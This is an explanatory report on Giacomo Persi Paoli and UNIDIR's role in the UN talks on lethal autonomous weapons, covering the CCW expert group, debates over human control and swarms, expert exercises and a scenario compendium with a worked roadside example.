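# Giacomo Persi Paoli and UNIDIR in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

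## The Geneva talks, UNIDIR and Persi Paoli's role

Giacomo Persi Paoli heads the Security and Technology Programme of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. The programme's subjects include lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that can find and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether and how to restrict such weapons, and UNIDIR has supplied those meetings with studies, briefings and exercises. The institute has no vote there, so any influence it has comes from shaping how delegates understand the problem.

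### The treaty and the expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It consists of a framework treaty and, so far, five protocols on particular types of weapon. The convention has 128 parties, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by the chair of the talks, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. They include all the major military powers, unlike the parties to some other weapons treaties.

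The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which started work in 2017. Its members are delegations that speak for their governments, not independent scientists. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group is also open to states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. These observers can contribute papers and expertise, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did in 2026, but they have no say in the decision.

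The GGE decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. One delegation can therefore block what a hundred others want, and the easiest way to win over the last objector is to cut whatever it dislikes. Pakistan's delegate described the effect in March 2026, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate recalled that at the end of the 2023 session, the chair was asking tired delegations in the early hours of the morning whether they could live with the text, and they ended up deleting almost all of it.

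At their meeting of 15–17 November 2023, the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures (Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, *Final report*, 2025). In diplomacy, "instrument" can mean almost any agreed document. Over the years delegations had proposed a binding treaty, a political declaration, a compilation of existing law with good practices, and no further action. The mandate's wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft without settling what form it would take. In den Bosch was firm that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC were asking for more than the mandate allowed when they called for a legally binding instrument.

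This was the group's first three-year mandate, with ten days of formal meetings a year. The parties wanted a report by their review conference at the end of 2026, and preferably a year earlier. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that governments agreed in November to open a path towards an international agreement.

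### The terms of the debate

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its duties come up constantly in the Geneva talks. Distinction requires attackers to attack only military targets, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible care to spare civilians, for instance by checking the target. All states in the talks accept that IHL applies to LAWS, but they disagree about how it applies and whether it is enough. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, gives the main argument for new law, which is that states developed these principles when only humans made such judgements,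 and that a weapon that selects its own target challenges that assumption. A common treaty would also keep countries from taking different approaches.

Much of the drafting since 2024 has gone into the "rolling text", the chair's successive drafts of what the elements might be. The chair, In den Bosch, called it a "best guess" and revised it after formal sessions. In 2025 it had five parts: a working characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability. In the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), delegations provisionally characterised a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. These three tasks are the weapon's "critical functions". The group worked on the understanding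 that no part of the text had reached consensus until all of it had.

The draft is based on what diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would prohibit LAWS that cannot be used in line with IHL and regulate the rest, for example by limiting the types of target or the area and duration of an operation. The Secretary-General called for something similar in his 2023 policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that the approach has gained support in the discussions although it is not part of the GGE's mandate. In October 2025, states still disagreed about the scope of the prohibitions and about whether regulation should be legal or political, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

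### An institute for all sides

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN and depends on voluntary contributions. It began working on autonomous weapons in 2013, before the first expert meeting. *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, an early paper from that project, noted that proposals already ranged from a ban on "killer robots" to a wait-and-see approach, while many states were still trying to understand the issues. It aimed to identify what governments should consider before choosing a policy.

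UNIDIR has mostly kept to that role, and the consensus rule gives it good reason to. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia's delegate at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions on these weapons, while Austria's wanted the parties to start negotiating a protocol. An institute that campaigned for either position would probably lose the other side as an audience, and it needs both. Russia also watches outside participants closely. Its delegate accepted the rules of procedure at the opening of the last GGE session on condition that non-governmental bodies did not politicise the work or accuse states, according to the United Nations transcript. UNIDIR is a UN body, not a campaign group, but it works in the same atmosphere.

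Persi Paoli and colleagues say that their compendium neither endorses LAWS nor offers legal conclusions, but they hope it will help states put the two-tier approach into practice. That aim is hard to reconcile with Russia's position. UNIDIR's publications carry a standard notice that the authors alone are responsible for the views in them, so a finding by one researcher is not a position of the institute or the UN.

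The funders of this work are a narrower group than its audience. The 2026 compendium acknowledges support from Microsoft and the governments of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, the Republic of Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Eight of the nine governments are European, and the list does not include Russia, China or the United States. The donors differ on policy. In 2022 Switzerland joined a group of states that wanted prohibitions and limits, while Britain and South Korea joined the United States in backing non-binding principles. There is no sign that donors dictated any finding, but a sceptical delegation could reasonably question the funding.

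### Persi Paoli's background

Before working in disarmament, Persi Paoli spent 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy, according to his official UNIDIR biography, *Giacomo Persi Paoli*. He then became an Associate Director at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he led work on science, technology and innovation in defence and security. He also directed its Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies, which specialised in scenario planning and strategic forecasting. He holds a doctorate in economics from the University of Rome. The exercises his programme now runs for diplomats clearly resemble the scenario work at RAND.

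He sits on the Expert Advisory Group of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international panel that works outside the CCW and covers more than weapons that choose their own targets. In Geneva he leads a programme whose researchers mostly publish under their own names. Of the UNIDIR publications in this section, he co-wrote only the compendium.

### How the work reaches delegates

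The studies are the oldest channel. Some are primers for readers without technical training, such as a 2018 introduction to AI and machine learning. Others argue a case. *Known Unknowns* (2021) argues that autonomous systems are certain to fail in some ways, although nobody can foresee which. Its reasoning is that a system performs as tested only if the data it collects in the field resemble the data its developers used, while conditions in war are harsh and changeable, and people try to deceive the system.

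Side events bring such findings to the delegates during the sessions, usually over the lunch break. On 6 March 2024 UNIDIR held one on gender bias in military AI with the missions of Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (2024), the organisers were concerned that oversights about gender can enter a system while people develop, deploy or regulate it, and they worried about similar biases over age, ethnicity and disability. A biased system could pick the wrong target or behave unpredictably, which makes bias a question of IHL as well as of equality. The panel was meant to connect reducing bias with the GGE's existing work on reducing risk. The group had already listed biased data sets as a matter for further study in 2019, but the event may have helped to keep attention on the issue. By 2025,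 in den Bosch was including measures against specific types of bias among the further steps that states might consider.

UNIDIR offers quarterly briefings to the UN's regional groups, which can help governments that lack specialists (UNIDIR, 2026). Between September 2020 and June 2021 it also ran regional table-top exercises, in which 198 experts from 75 countries discussed the technical, military and legal effects of using autonomy at various steps of the targeting process. During the GGE's final session in 2026, the institute held four early-morning workshops built on scenarios from the compendium. UNODA advertised them on the official meeting page as open to all delegates on a first-come, first-served basis.

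### Two attempts to map the debate

UNIDIR published two papers to organize the material of the talks, one categorizing the institute's own research and the other categorizing states' proposals. Persi Paoli did not write either paper.

The first is by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They arranged the findings of the 15 in-depth studies that UNIDIR had produced since 2013 under six topics from the GGE's discussions: definitions, the characteristics of the weapons, the human element, responsibility, ethics and legal reviews. For each topic, they summarized what delegations had said and then presented the institute's findings.

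On definitions, for instance, they distinguish autonomy, a system's latitude in how it reaches its goals, from intelligence, its ability to work out the best way of reaching them. People decide how much autonomy to grant, and a more intelligent machine does not automatically have more of it. They describe three ways to define an autonomous weapon: by its technical features, by the role left to the human, or by the tasks it can carry out alone. A definition may combine these, as the GGE's December 2025 wording does by naming three tasks and adding that no operator intervenes in them. No evidence links that wording to the paper.

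Spazian and colleagues also report that systems which perform every step of a mission autonomously are probably not feasible, militarily desirable or lawful, but that limited autonomy in specific tasks could be both feasible and legal. They infer from the argument about data that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a particular failure that nobody could have anticipated. They add that everyone knows such systems fail, and that this knowledge might itself be a ground for expecting harm.

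The second paper, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2022), began as a supporting document for a UNIDIR round table on 30 May 2022. The version released that July compares six proposals under ten themes. Anand and Puscas copied the relevant wording of each proposal into a table for each theme, then looked across the tables for shared language, differences and gaps. The proposals had very different purposes. Ten delegations, including Argentina and the Philippines, wanted a binding protocol, while Britain suggested a manual on how existing law applies. The sponsors of all six nonetheless accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that IHL applies in full. The paper ends with questions for delegations to take into the GGE's July session.

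The 2023 update by Anand and Puscas, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, covers further submissions, including papers from China and Russia, and adds an eleventh theme, the potential benefits of autonomy in weapons. Both versions are descriptive and disclaim any judgement on the merits of a proposal. That restraint was useful because New Zealand and Switzerland, which funded the paper, had both signed one of the six proposals in the original comparison.

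There is little evidence that the GGE used either paper. UNODA's resource page for the talks lists twelve UNIDIR publications, including the 2023 resource paper but not the 2021 mapping paper. Anyone may ask the office to add a link, so a listing does not show that delegates relied on the work. No known GGE document or delegation's statement cites either paper. When in den Bosch presented the group's final report in September 2026, he described the rolling text as a synthesis of states' own proposals and positions. Anand and Puscas had sorted much the same kind of material, but he did not mention their paper. Delegates may still have used its tables to prepare, since they would have had little reason to cite them.

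## Does human control mean operating the weapon or the wider decision to use force?

Delegates in Geneva broadly agree that people must stay involved when a weapon can choose its own target, and most think this requires more than a chance to abort the attack at the last moment. They disagree about whether an operator has to control the weapon itself, by approving each target or being able to call off the attack. Persi Paoli and his co-authors have argued since 2020 that this view is too narrow, because commanders and planners decide much of what happens in an attack before anyone launches a weapon. If they are right, a weapon that nobody can contact might still be under human control.

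### The 2020 framework

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who then led UNIDIR's research on AI and autonomy, wrote *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (2020) with Persi Paoli. They drew the process that leads to an attack as an iceberg. The use of the weapon is the visible tip, and the earlier decisions are under water, with the political ones at the bottom.

The text accompanying the drawing in Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) begins with the political leaders who decide whether to intervene. They must respect the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence. Three levels of military command then narrow the decision. Strategic commanders turn the political aim into military objectives, operational commanders turn those objectives into concrete tasks, and tactical commanders direct the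 units, people and weapons that may meet the enemy. At every level, orders must respect the mandate for the operation, IHL and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own instructions on when it may use force.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) explain in *Swarm Robotics* that each decision limits the next. They give the example of a targeteer, a specialist who analyses and proposes targets, who narrows the commander's options by proposing one target over others. They also quote Neta Crawford's argument that the causes of many civilian deaths may lie in the organisation, even though individuals drop the bombs.

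The framework fits a planned air strike well because deliberate targeting leaves time for analysis. It fits faster fighting less well. In dynamic targeting, forces attack targets they identified too late for the normal process, so the earlier layers involve less analysis. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli leave out self-defence and direct contact between enemy forces, where a fast autonomous weapon might be most tempting. They offer the framework as a guide for discussion and set no minimum level of human involvement, so a government could follow it faithfully and still leave the last step to a machine.

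### Commanding a swarm

Swarms are a hard case for any idea of control. For their swarm study, published a few months before the framework, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reviewed the literature, conducted 21 interviews and held a focus group with 15 experts. They define a swarm as a system of robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a common goal. The 1,218 drones in Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm in this sense, because an external computer commanded each one.

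An operator can command a swarm in several ways. The simplest is a concrete instruction, such as to go to an area, look for red objects and form a protective boundary around them, although programmers must first define "red object" and "boundary". Researchers were also trying to convey broader intentions, such as "secure the perimeter", and let the robots work out the details. In other designs, the operator picks a behaviour from a library installed on every robot, or approves plans that the machines propose. Commanders can also limit where and when the swarm operates. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from a military aircraft, planners expected a flight plan for each drone. The drones worked out their routes as they flew, so the planners had to consider a box of airspace for the whole group instead.

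One person cannot steer every robot in a large swarm because there are too many movements to direct at once. One expert said in an interview that people were still far from being able to work intuitively with swarms of close to 250 robots. Steering each robot would also sacrifice much of the speed and resilience that a swarm gets from robots responding to one another without waiting for orders. Programmers therefore leave spacing, routes, the division of tasks and even target identification to algorithms. The robots may follow a leader, settle a choice through something like a vote or an auction, or react to their neighbours. In UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a short version of the study, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this last method to musicians in a jazz ensemble. Reacting to neighbours can produce group behaviour that nobody programmed, and researchers had no general method for explaining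 how that behaviour follows from the rules inside each robot.

Tighter control can also make a swarm more vulnerable. A swarm in which one robot passes on all the orders is more predictable, but an enemy may cripple it by destroying that robot. If every robot works out for itself how to carry out a general order, the swarm survives losses better but its actions are harder to foresee. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked the designs on these qualities using their own judgement, because no military swarm was yet in operation to provide data. The Technology Innovation Institute (2026), which develops swarms, says that small and fairly cheap robots can now act without outside control in many more situations.

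They conclude that human involvement has to shift from the single robot to the whole swarm, and they reject the claim that a swarm is inevitably beyond human control. But they also write that, once people have planned the mission and launched the swarm, it could be said to exercise tactical control over its own parts. This is a large concession, because tactical control may include choosing which object to hit.

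Persi Paoli's own public remarks are more cautious than the studies. In the 2020 UNIDIR press release *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations*, he called the right multilateral response to military AI one of the most polarising arms control questions of the past decade, without proposing an answer. In March 2022 he discussed the technical and operational features of swarms in *Will Military Swarms Be the Next Weapon of Mass Destruction?*, a Geneva Graduate Institute podcast. His interviewers, Paola Gaeta and Marta Bo, came from a project on criminal responsibility for war crimes when people and machines share targeting decisions.

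### What experts chose in the exercises

UNIDIR's regional table-top exercises asked experts how much autonomy they would accept. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021) explain in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* that, after a pilot, they limited the exercises to the final stage of using force to leave time for detail. The results therefore cannot show how well earlier decisions work as a form of control.

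The organisers divided a mission into five steps: finding the target, fixing and tracking it, making a final check of the risks and the law, attacking, and assessing the result. For each step, participants chose among four arrangements. An operator could have full direct control, approve the machine's actions ("in the loop"), supervise the machine and step in if necessary ("on the loop"), or play no part ("off the loop"). Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful and legal experts what was lawful. They did this first in general terms and then for four scenarios that differed in the type of target and the risk to civilians.

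Few participants chose either full direct control or full autonomy for every step. Participants accepted the most autonomy in finding and tracking. For the final check, when civilians were at higher risk, the legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while the others were open to a machine that needed human approval. Participants usually wanted the strictest control over the attack itself. But when they knew where the target was and civilians faced little or no risk, opinion split almost evenly across all four options, including no human involvement.

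UNIDIR meant the scores to prompt discussion, not to be used for statistical analysis. All four scenarios took place on land in a war between two states. Participants had no information about the enemy's capabilities and assumed that technology would develop gradually over the next five to ten years. Persi Paoli and colleagues still flatly ruled out full autonomy across every step. The results do not justify so firm a conclusion, because the participants reached no consensus.

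Keeping an operator in or on the loop does not guarantee control either. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study on which Persi Paoli advised, found that screens and control panels give an operator effective control only if they are easy to use and the operator is adequately trained. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. People supervising a machine for long periods make more errors, and a weapon whose operator cannot override it is in effect autonomous "by neglect". Extra information may not help. If a screen shows an 87% probability that a target is legitimate, the operator still has to decide, perhaps in seconds, whether that is enough. But Puscas also gives a good reason to keep an operator linked to the weapon, which is that the operator can step in when conditions change and the planners' assumptions no longer hold.

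### The wording from 2019 to 2026

The GGE's language has moved between the narrow and the wide idea. In 2019 states agreed on a guiding principle about "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure compliance with IHL. The amount of interaction needed would depend on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities, among other things. Governments with opposite views could accept this. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli noted that some states wanted direct control at all times, while others thought designing the weapon and setting its limits could be enough.

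By July 2024 the chair's draft referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Another sentence covered weapons that require only nominal human input after activation. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed that sentence in its *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations, but the December 2025 version no longer includes it. Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) still listed the characterisation of LAWS and human control among the main disagreements.

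Reaching Critical Will's newsletter, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records that the chair then put "identify" back beside "select and engage", replaced "user" with "operator", and moved the clause on control from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to LAWS. Some delegations worried that "identify" would exclude too many weapons, so the chair added that a system can still count as a LAWS when a person sets the parameters of its targets.

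In the December version, the GGE on LAWS described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for compliance with international law. To ensure it, states "should" have a human assess the legal obligations and prevent the weapon from changing its mission significantly without human intervention. They should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build it to deactivate or destroy itself. None of these measures expressly requires an operator to watch the weapon or approve each attack.

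The June 2026 draft referred to "the appropriate level of human judgement and control" and named the operational context as one factor in deciding that level. While delegations were completing the final report, the phrase became "control and human judgment". Because "human" now described only "judgment", someone might argue that an algorithm can supply the control. Greece preferred the earlier wording, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

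The chair, in den Bosch, put the group's understanding of the characterisation on record hours before it adopted the report in September, according to the machine-made United Nations transcript. The characterisation depends on what a system can do, not the purpose or main function its designers had in mind. The chair also explained that people have chosen a target themselves if they pick out a specific group, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it selects within that class, it can still be a LAWS. The group therefore used the narrow question of who picks the object to attack to decide which weapons are autonomous, and the wider idea of human control to set out what states should do about them.

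In their 2026 compendium, Persi Paoli and colleagues use separate terms for the two ideas. They note that people often take "human control" to mean direct operation of the weapon, and they use "judgement" for the wider process, from the design of the system to decisions on when, how and under what conditions to use force. They suggest discussing the level of control over each of the three critical functions and then, separately, how design, doctrine and rules of engagement help or hinder compliance with IHL. The 2020 framework had applied "control" to the whole chain of decisions. The newer usage makes evasion harder, because a state that relies on careful planning still has to say what control it keeps over the weapon.

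### The case for firmer requirements

Critics object that none of this lets a state determine when control is missing. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It does not insist on that term, but it objects that the rolling text directed states to ensure control without making clear that a weapon without it is illegal. It also wants the group to restore a deleted passage under which a weapon's effects had to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. The December text requires only that those people can adequately anticipate and control the effects.

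Accountability is another reason for a firm rule. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. Before the final session, the coalition reminded delegations that the talks were about preventing the erosion of human decision-making and that this needed strong rules, according to the peace organisation WILPF.

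The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and allow the rest only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC has also recommended limits on duration, area and scale, and would restrict use to situations without civilians. Commanders can meet these conditions before launch, so the ICRC is not asking for a person to operate the weapon directly. It accepts much of the wider view of control, but wants the law to set the conditions instead of leaving them to each state's judgment.

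Turkey's statement on the last evening of the talks shows why critics want this. Its delegate put on record that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing IHL, so on Turkey's reading the clause on control forbids nothing that IHL allows. The delegate also said that the references do not require constant direct control at every phase, which hardly anyone demands, and that the text does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised earlier.

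The best defence of "context" is that no single rule would suit every attack. An operator's approval may be vital in a city but add little in an empty stretch of sea. This is a good reason to vary the requirements, but it does not rule out a minimum that applies everywhere.

### A swarm that loses contact

Suppose a commander sends twenty armed drones on a thirty-minute mission to destroy armoured vehicles within a set area of open country. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the commander's link to the drones, and then a bus full of civilians drives into the area.

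On the wider view, people have made the important decisions. They chose the type of target, the area and the time limit, and checked the plan against the law. If the drones shut themselves down after half an hour, the mission might well satisfy the measures in the December 2025 draft. The critics' main concern is that nobody can now see the bus or call off the attack.

The exercises give the critics some support. The legal experts thought that someone must check that an attack is still lawful at the moment of delivery. They would accept an operator's approval or veto in place of direct control, but they assumed that the operator would keep some form of contact with the system. If contact failed, they wanted measures to stop the system from doing anything that could break the law. The military experts disagreed. Some saw the ability to fight without a link as an important advantage, while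 others warned that the commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that control is impossible without some form of feedback. By that standard, a commander who gets no feedback from a swarm has lost control of it, even though the commander's orders still apply.

Planners can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what happens when the link fails. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe how a military drone that loses contact starts a countdown, flies to a set area and waits, and may then return to base or make a controlled crash. There would be much less disagreement if a swarm broke off its attack in the same way. A swarm that carries on is harder to justify. The ICRC would allow this only where there are no civilians, which is difficult to guarantee, as the bus shows. Under the wording that Human Rights Watch wants restored, the commander would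 also have to be able to predict and explain the swarm's effects, which may be impossible if the drones simply react to one another.

Trials could settle part of this. Testers could jam the link, move civilian vehicles into the area after launch, and count how often the drones attack something the commander would have spared. They could also ask commanders to predict what the swarm will do and compare the predictions with what happens. They could then repeat the trial with the link intact to see how often operators catch a mistake in time. States would have good reason to require a swarm to stop when it loses contact if operators catch many mistakes. If they catch few, as Puscas's findings on vigilance suggest they might, a live link adds little and the limits set before launch deserve more weight. Neither the swarm study nor the exercises produced such data.

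The legal experts left open whether IHL reserves judgements such as proportionality for people, and trials cannot settle that question. If IHL does reserve them, a swarm must not continue on its own once the bus has made a new judgement necessary, however rarely the swarm makes mistakes.

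## Can scenarios clarify how the laws of war apply?

States in the Geneva talks disagree about what IHL requires when a force uses LAWS in a particular attack. UNIDIR has worked on this problem since 2024, first collecting the views of governments and experts, then writing a set of fictional battle scenarios for officials and lawyers to work through. People who disagree about the law in general may find out exactly where they differ when they apply it to the same scenario. That would not satisfy the governments and campaigners who think the law is missing a rule.

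### Two studies of existing views

In UNIDIR's *The Interpretation and Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska summarised what states, scholars and other experts had said in public. They found the statements hard to compare because their form and content differed so much. Speakers who described a measure to protect civilians often did not say whether IHL required it. This matters because a state can drop such a measure at any time unless the law requires it.

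In *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), Yasmin Afina, a researcher in Persi Paoli's programme, reported what officials said in private. She drew on meetings that UNIDIR held between November 2024 and February 2025 in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore, and on separate talks with individual representatives. Government experts on law, policy and defence attended the meetings, along with some scholars. They worked through scenarios, discussed the duties that apply before, during and after an attack, and considered what kind of document might record the results. Persi Paoli wrote neither study, though Afina thanks him for reviewing hers.

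The meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many states held each view. None of the four meetings was for Eastern Europe, the UN regional group that includes Russia.

Afina found that participants brought with them legal disputes that long predate LAWS. One is over which civilians count as taking a direct part in the fighting and so lose their protection from attack. Autonomy makes this dispute harder to leave unresolved. A soldier can judge a doubtful case on the spot, but for a weapon that selects its own targets, someone has to turn the rule into data and settings beforehand. Afina gives the example of regions where herders carry guns to protect their livestock. A weapon trained to treat anyone with a gun as a fighter could kill them.

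Persi Paoli and colleagues later wrote in summary that many of the differences over LAWS stem from long-standing ones, which the weapons amplify. Afina's own account reports more disagreement on this point. Some participants thought LAWS raise no new legal issue, because responsibility still lies with whoever decides to deploy the weapon. Others saw a new problem of accountability when a weapon selects and attacks targets without any human oversight. This split closely follows the one over a treaty, since those who see only old problems tend to think existing law is enough. Calling the disputes mostly old therefore favours the side that sees no need for a treaty, even if nobody intends it.

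Participants found it easier to discuss practical measures than to agree on an interpretation. They suggested testing weapons under local conditions before accepting them, limiting where and for how long they operate, and withdrawing a weapon while investigators look into a suspected breach. Supporters of a prohibition treaty also wanted such measures, as long as the work did not undermine their larger aim. Some duties got almost no attention, and no meeting took up a defender's duty to protect civilians under its own control, for example by moving them away from military targets.

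UNIDIR presented the findings at a GGE side event on 7 March 2025. According to UNIDIR's *The application of international humanitarian law* (2025), the programme included the launch of Goussac and Pacholska's paper and reflections from representatives of the four countries that had hosted the meetings.

### The Scenario Compendium

On 3 March 2026, UNIDIR previewed what it then called a field manual at another side event, with sample scenarios and legal questions, according to UNODA. UNIDIR's *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) gave April as the publication date, but the work came out on 15 June as the *Scenario Compendium*, by Persi Paoli, Ioana Puscas and Afina. The new title suits it better, since a field manual normally tells soldiers what to do.

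The compendium contains 43 scenarios. Twenty-nine are set in a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, with ten on land, eleven at sea and eight in the air. The other 14 pit Alpha against an armed group, because some rules of IHL differ when only one side is a state. Alpha has better technology, Beta has larger forces, and both have autonomous weapons.

UNIDIR developed the scenarios with military, technical, legal and academic experts between September 2025 and January 2026. Separate groups covered land, sea and air. They began by listing the kinds of operation in which armed forces might use force, whether or not anyone would want LAWS for them, and agreed on a common template. Then they turned entries on the list into stories, tested a sample and commented on one another's work. Because the groups started from ordinary military tasks, the scenarios are not limited to situations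 in which LAWS would do well.

Each scenario opens with a narrative that stops just before the use of force. It then describes the mission and targets, and some ways of using LAWS with the main risks of each. Persi Paoli and colleagues do not rank these options or judge whether they are legal. Variables come next, such as the quality of intelligence or the danger to civilians, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain setting. The scenario ends with legal questions grouped by principle. The authors leave out particular weapons, military doctrine and rules of engagement so that each government can add its own.

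An exercise has eight steps:

1. Decide what the exercise is for, such as testing a policy or assessing a particular weapon.
2. Choose the type of conflict, the domain and the scenario.
3. Set the starting conditions and add any national rules that apply.
4. Pick one way of using LAWS, with its target and intended effect.
5. Analyse the legal risks, the human judgement and control that the situation calls for, and the safeguards and technical capabilities it would take to comply.
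6. Change a variable or the way of using LAWS, and reconsider the conclusions.
7. Compare results across options, domains, levels of difficulty or countries.
8. Record the findings and whatever still needs clarifying.

Participants can also start from a scenario and ask what a weapon would have to be capable of before anyone could lawfully use it there, rather than whether an existing weapon could lawfully do the job. These questions are mainly about what the law requires, whereas in its earlier table-top exercises UNIDIR had asked experts how much autonomy they would accept.

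### A worked example: civilians on the road

Scenario Land-105 takes place on a secondary road through contested territory. Civilians keep using the road to reach their farms and markets, or because the fighting has displaced them. Short clashes there have repeatedly disrupted Alpha's troop movements. As an Alpha supply convoy approaches, reports come in of Beta infantry gathering near a bend, the site of earlier incidents. Civilian vehicles are bunching up, and dust and roadside plants block the view. Alpha's troops may attack only Beta forces that they have positively identified and pose an immediate threat to the route.

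Participants can vary five conditions:

| Condition | Favourable | Adverse | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Surveillance confirms Beta infantry before any attack | Reports are patchy after first contact | Analysts disagree about whether the incidents are military |
| Civilian traffic | Lighter than usual, or on another route | Constant | Rises and falls unpredictably |
| Visibility | Clear along parts of the road | Poor because of dust, plants and terrain | Changes quickly |
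| Distance | Civilian vehicles are well away from the target | Fighting takes place at close range | Varies unpredictably |
| Identification | Armed people clearly differ from civilians | Armed people look like civilians | Nobody knows who the people are or which side they support |

Suppose participants choose a LAWS that patrols the whole route and attacks Beta units before they can ambush the convoy. They first assume that fighters are easy to tell from civilians and change nothing else in the scenario. The compendium gives no answers, so the ones below are only illustrations.

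Under these conditions, compliance with the rule of distinction depends largely on how well the weapon performs. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what data the weapon uses to classify a target, and tests could show how reliably it recognises a Beta uniform through dust. They also ask what "immediate threat" means and whether the weapon would assess it. IHL generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, so this limit comes from Alpha's orders. A government with looser orders could reach a different result with the same reading of the law. Proportionality needs continuous attention even here, because the expected harm to civilians changes as cars enter and leave the area.

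Participants then change one condition so that the armed people look like civilians. The question about distinction changes from how well the weapon recognises a uniform to whether anything its sensors can detect would justify an attack. A rifle may not be enough on a road that farmers use, and the authors ask whether the training data reflect local customs. IHL presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so one reasonable answer is that the weapon must not fire without much better evidence than appearance. Some governments might accept behaviour such as aiming at the convoy as evidence, while others might insist that only a person can interpret it. If the armed people turn out to be local civilians instead of Beta soldiers, the old dispute about direct participation also arises.

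Proportionality becomes harder to assess for the same reason. If planners cannot tell who is a civilian, they do not know whether to count a death as civilian harm or military advantage.

The duty of precautions also requires more in this scenario. IHL requires an effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A warning might get civilians off the road, but it would also reveal to Beta's infantry that Alpha had found them. The authors ask whether the weapon can deliver a warning and how it would determine whether one was appropriate. A commander also has to consider other means, such as a checkpoint where soldiers could question drivers and look into vehicles. That option makes the case for an autonomous patrol much weaker than it was when the enemy wore uniforms.

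The duty to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering is the same in both versions. Even on an empty road with uniformed infantry, a weapon that cannot recognise surrender would create a serious legal problem.

A group that reached these answers could turn them into a rule of use that allows the patrol to operate only while fighters are identifiable. Such a rule is more useful than a general promise to comply with IHL, but the group would still have to decide who or what should notice when fighters are no longer identifiable.

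### Comparing views without revealing secrets

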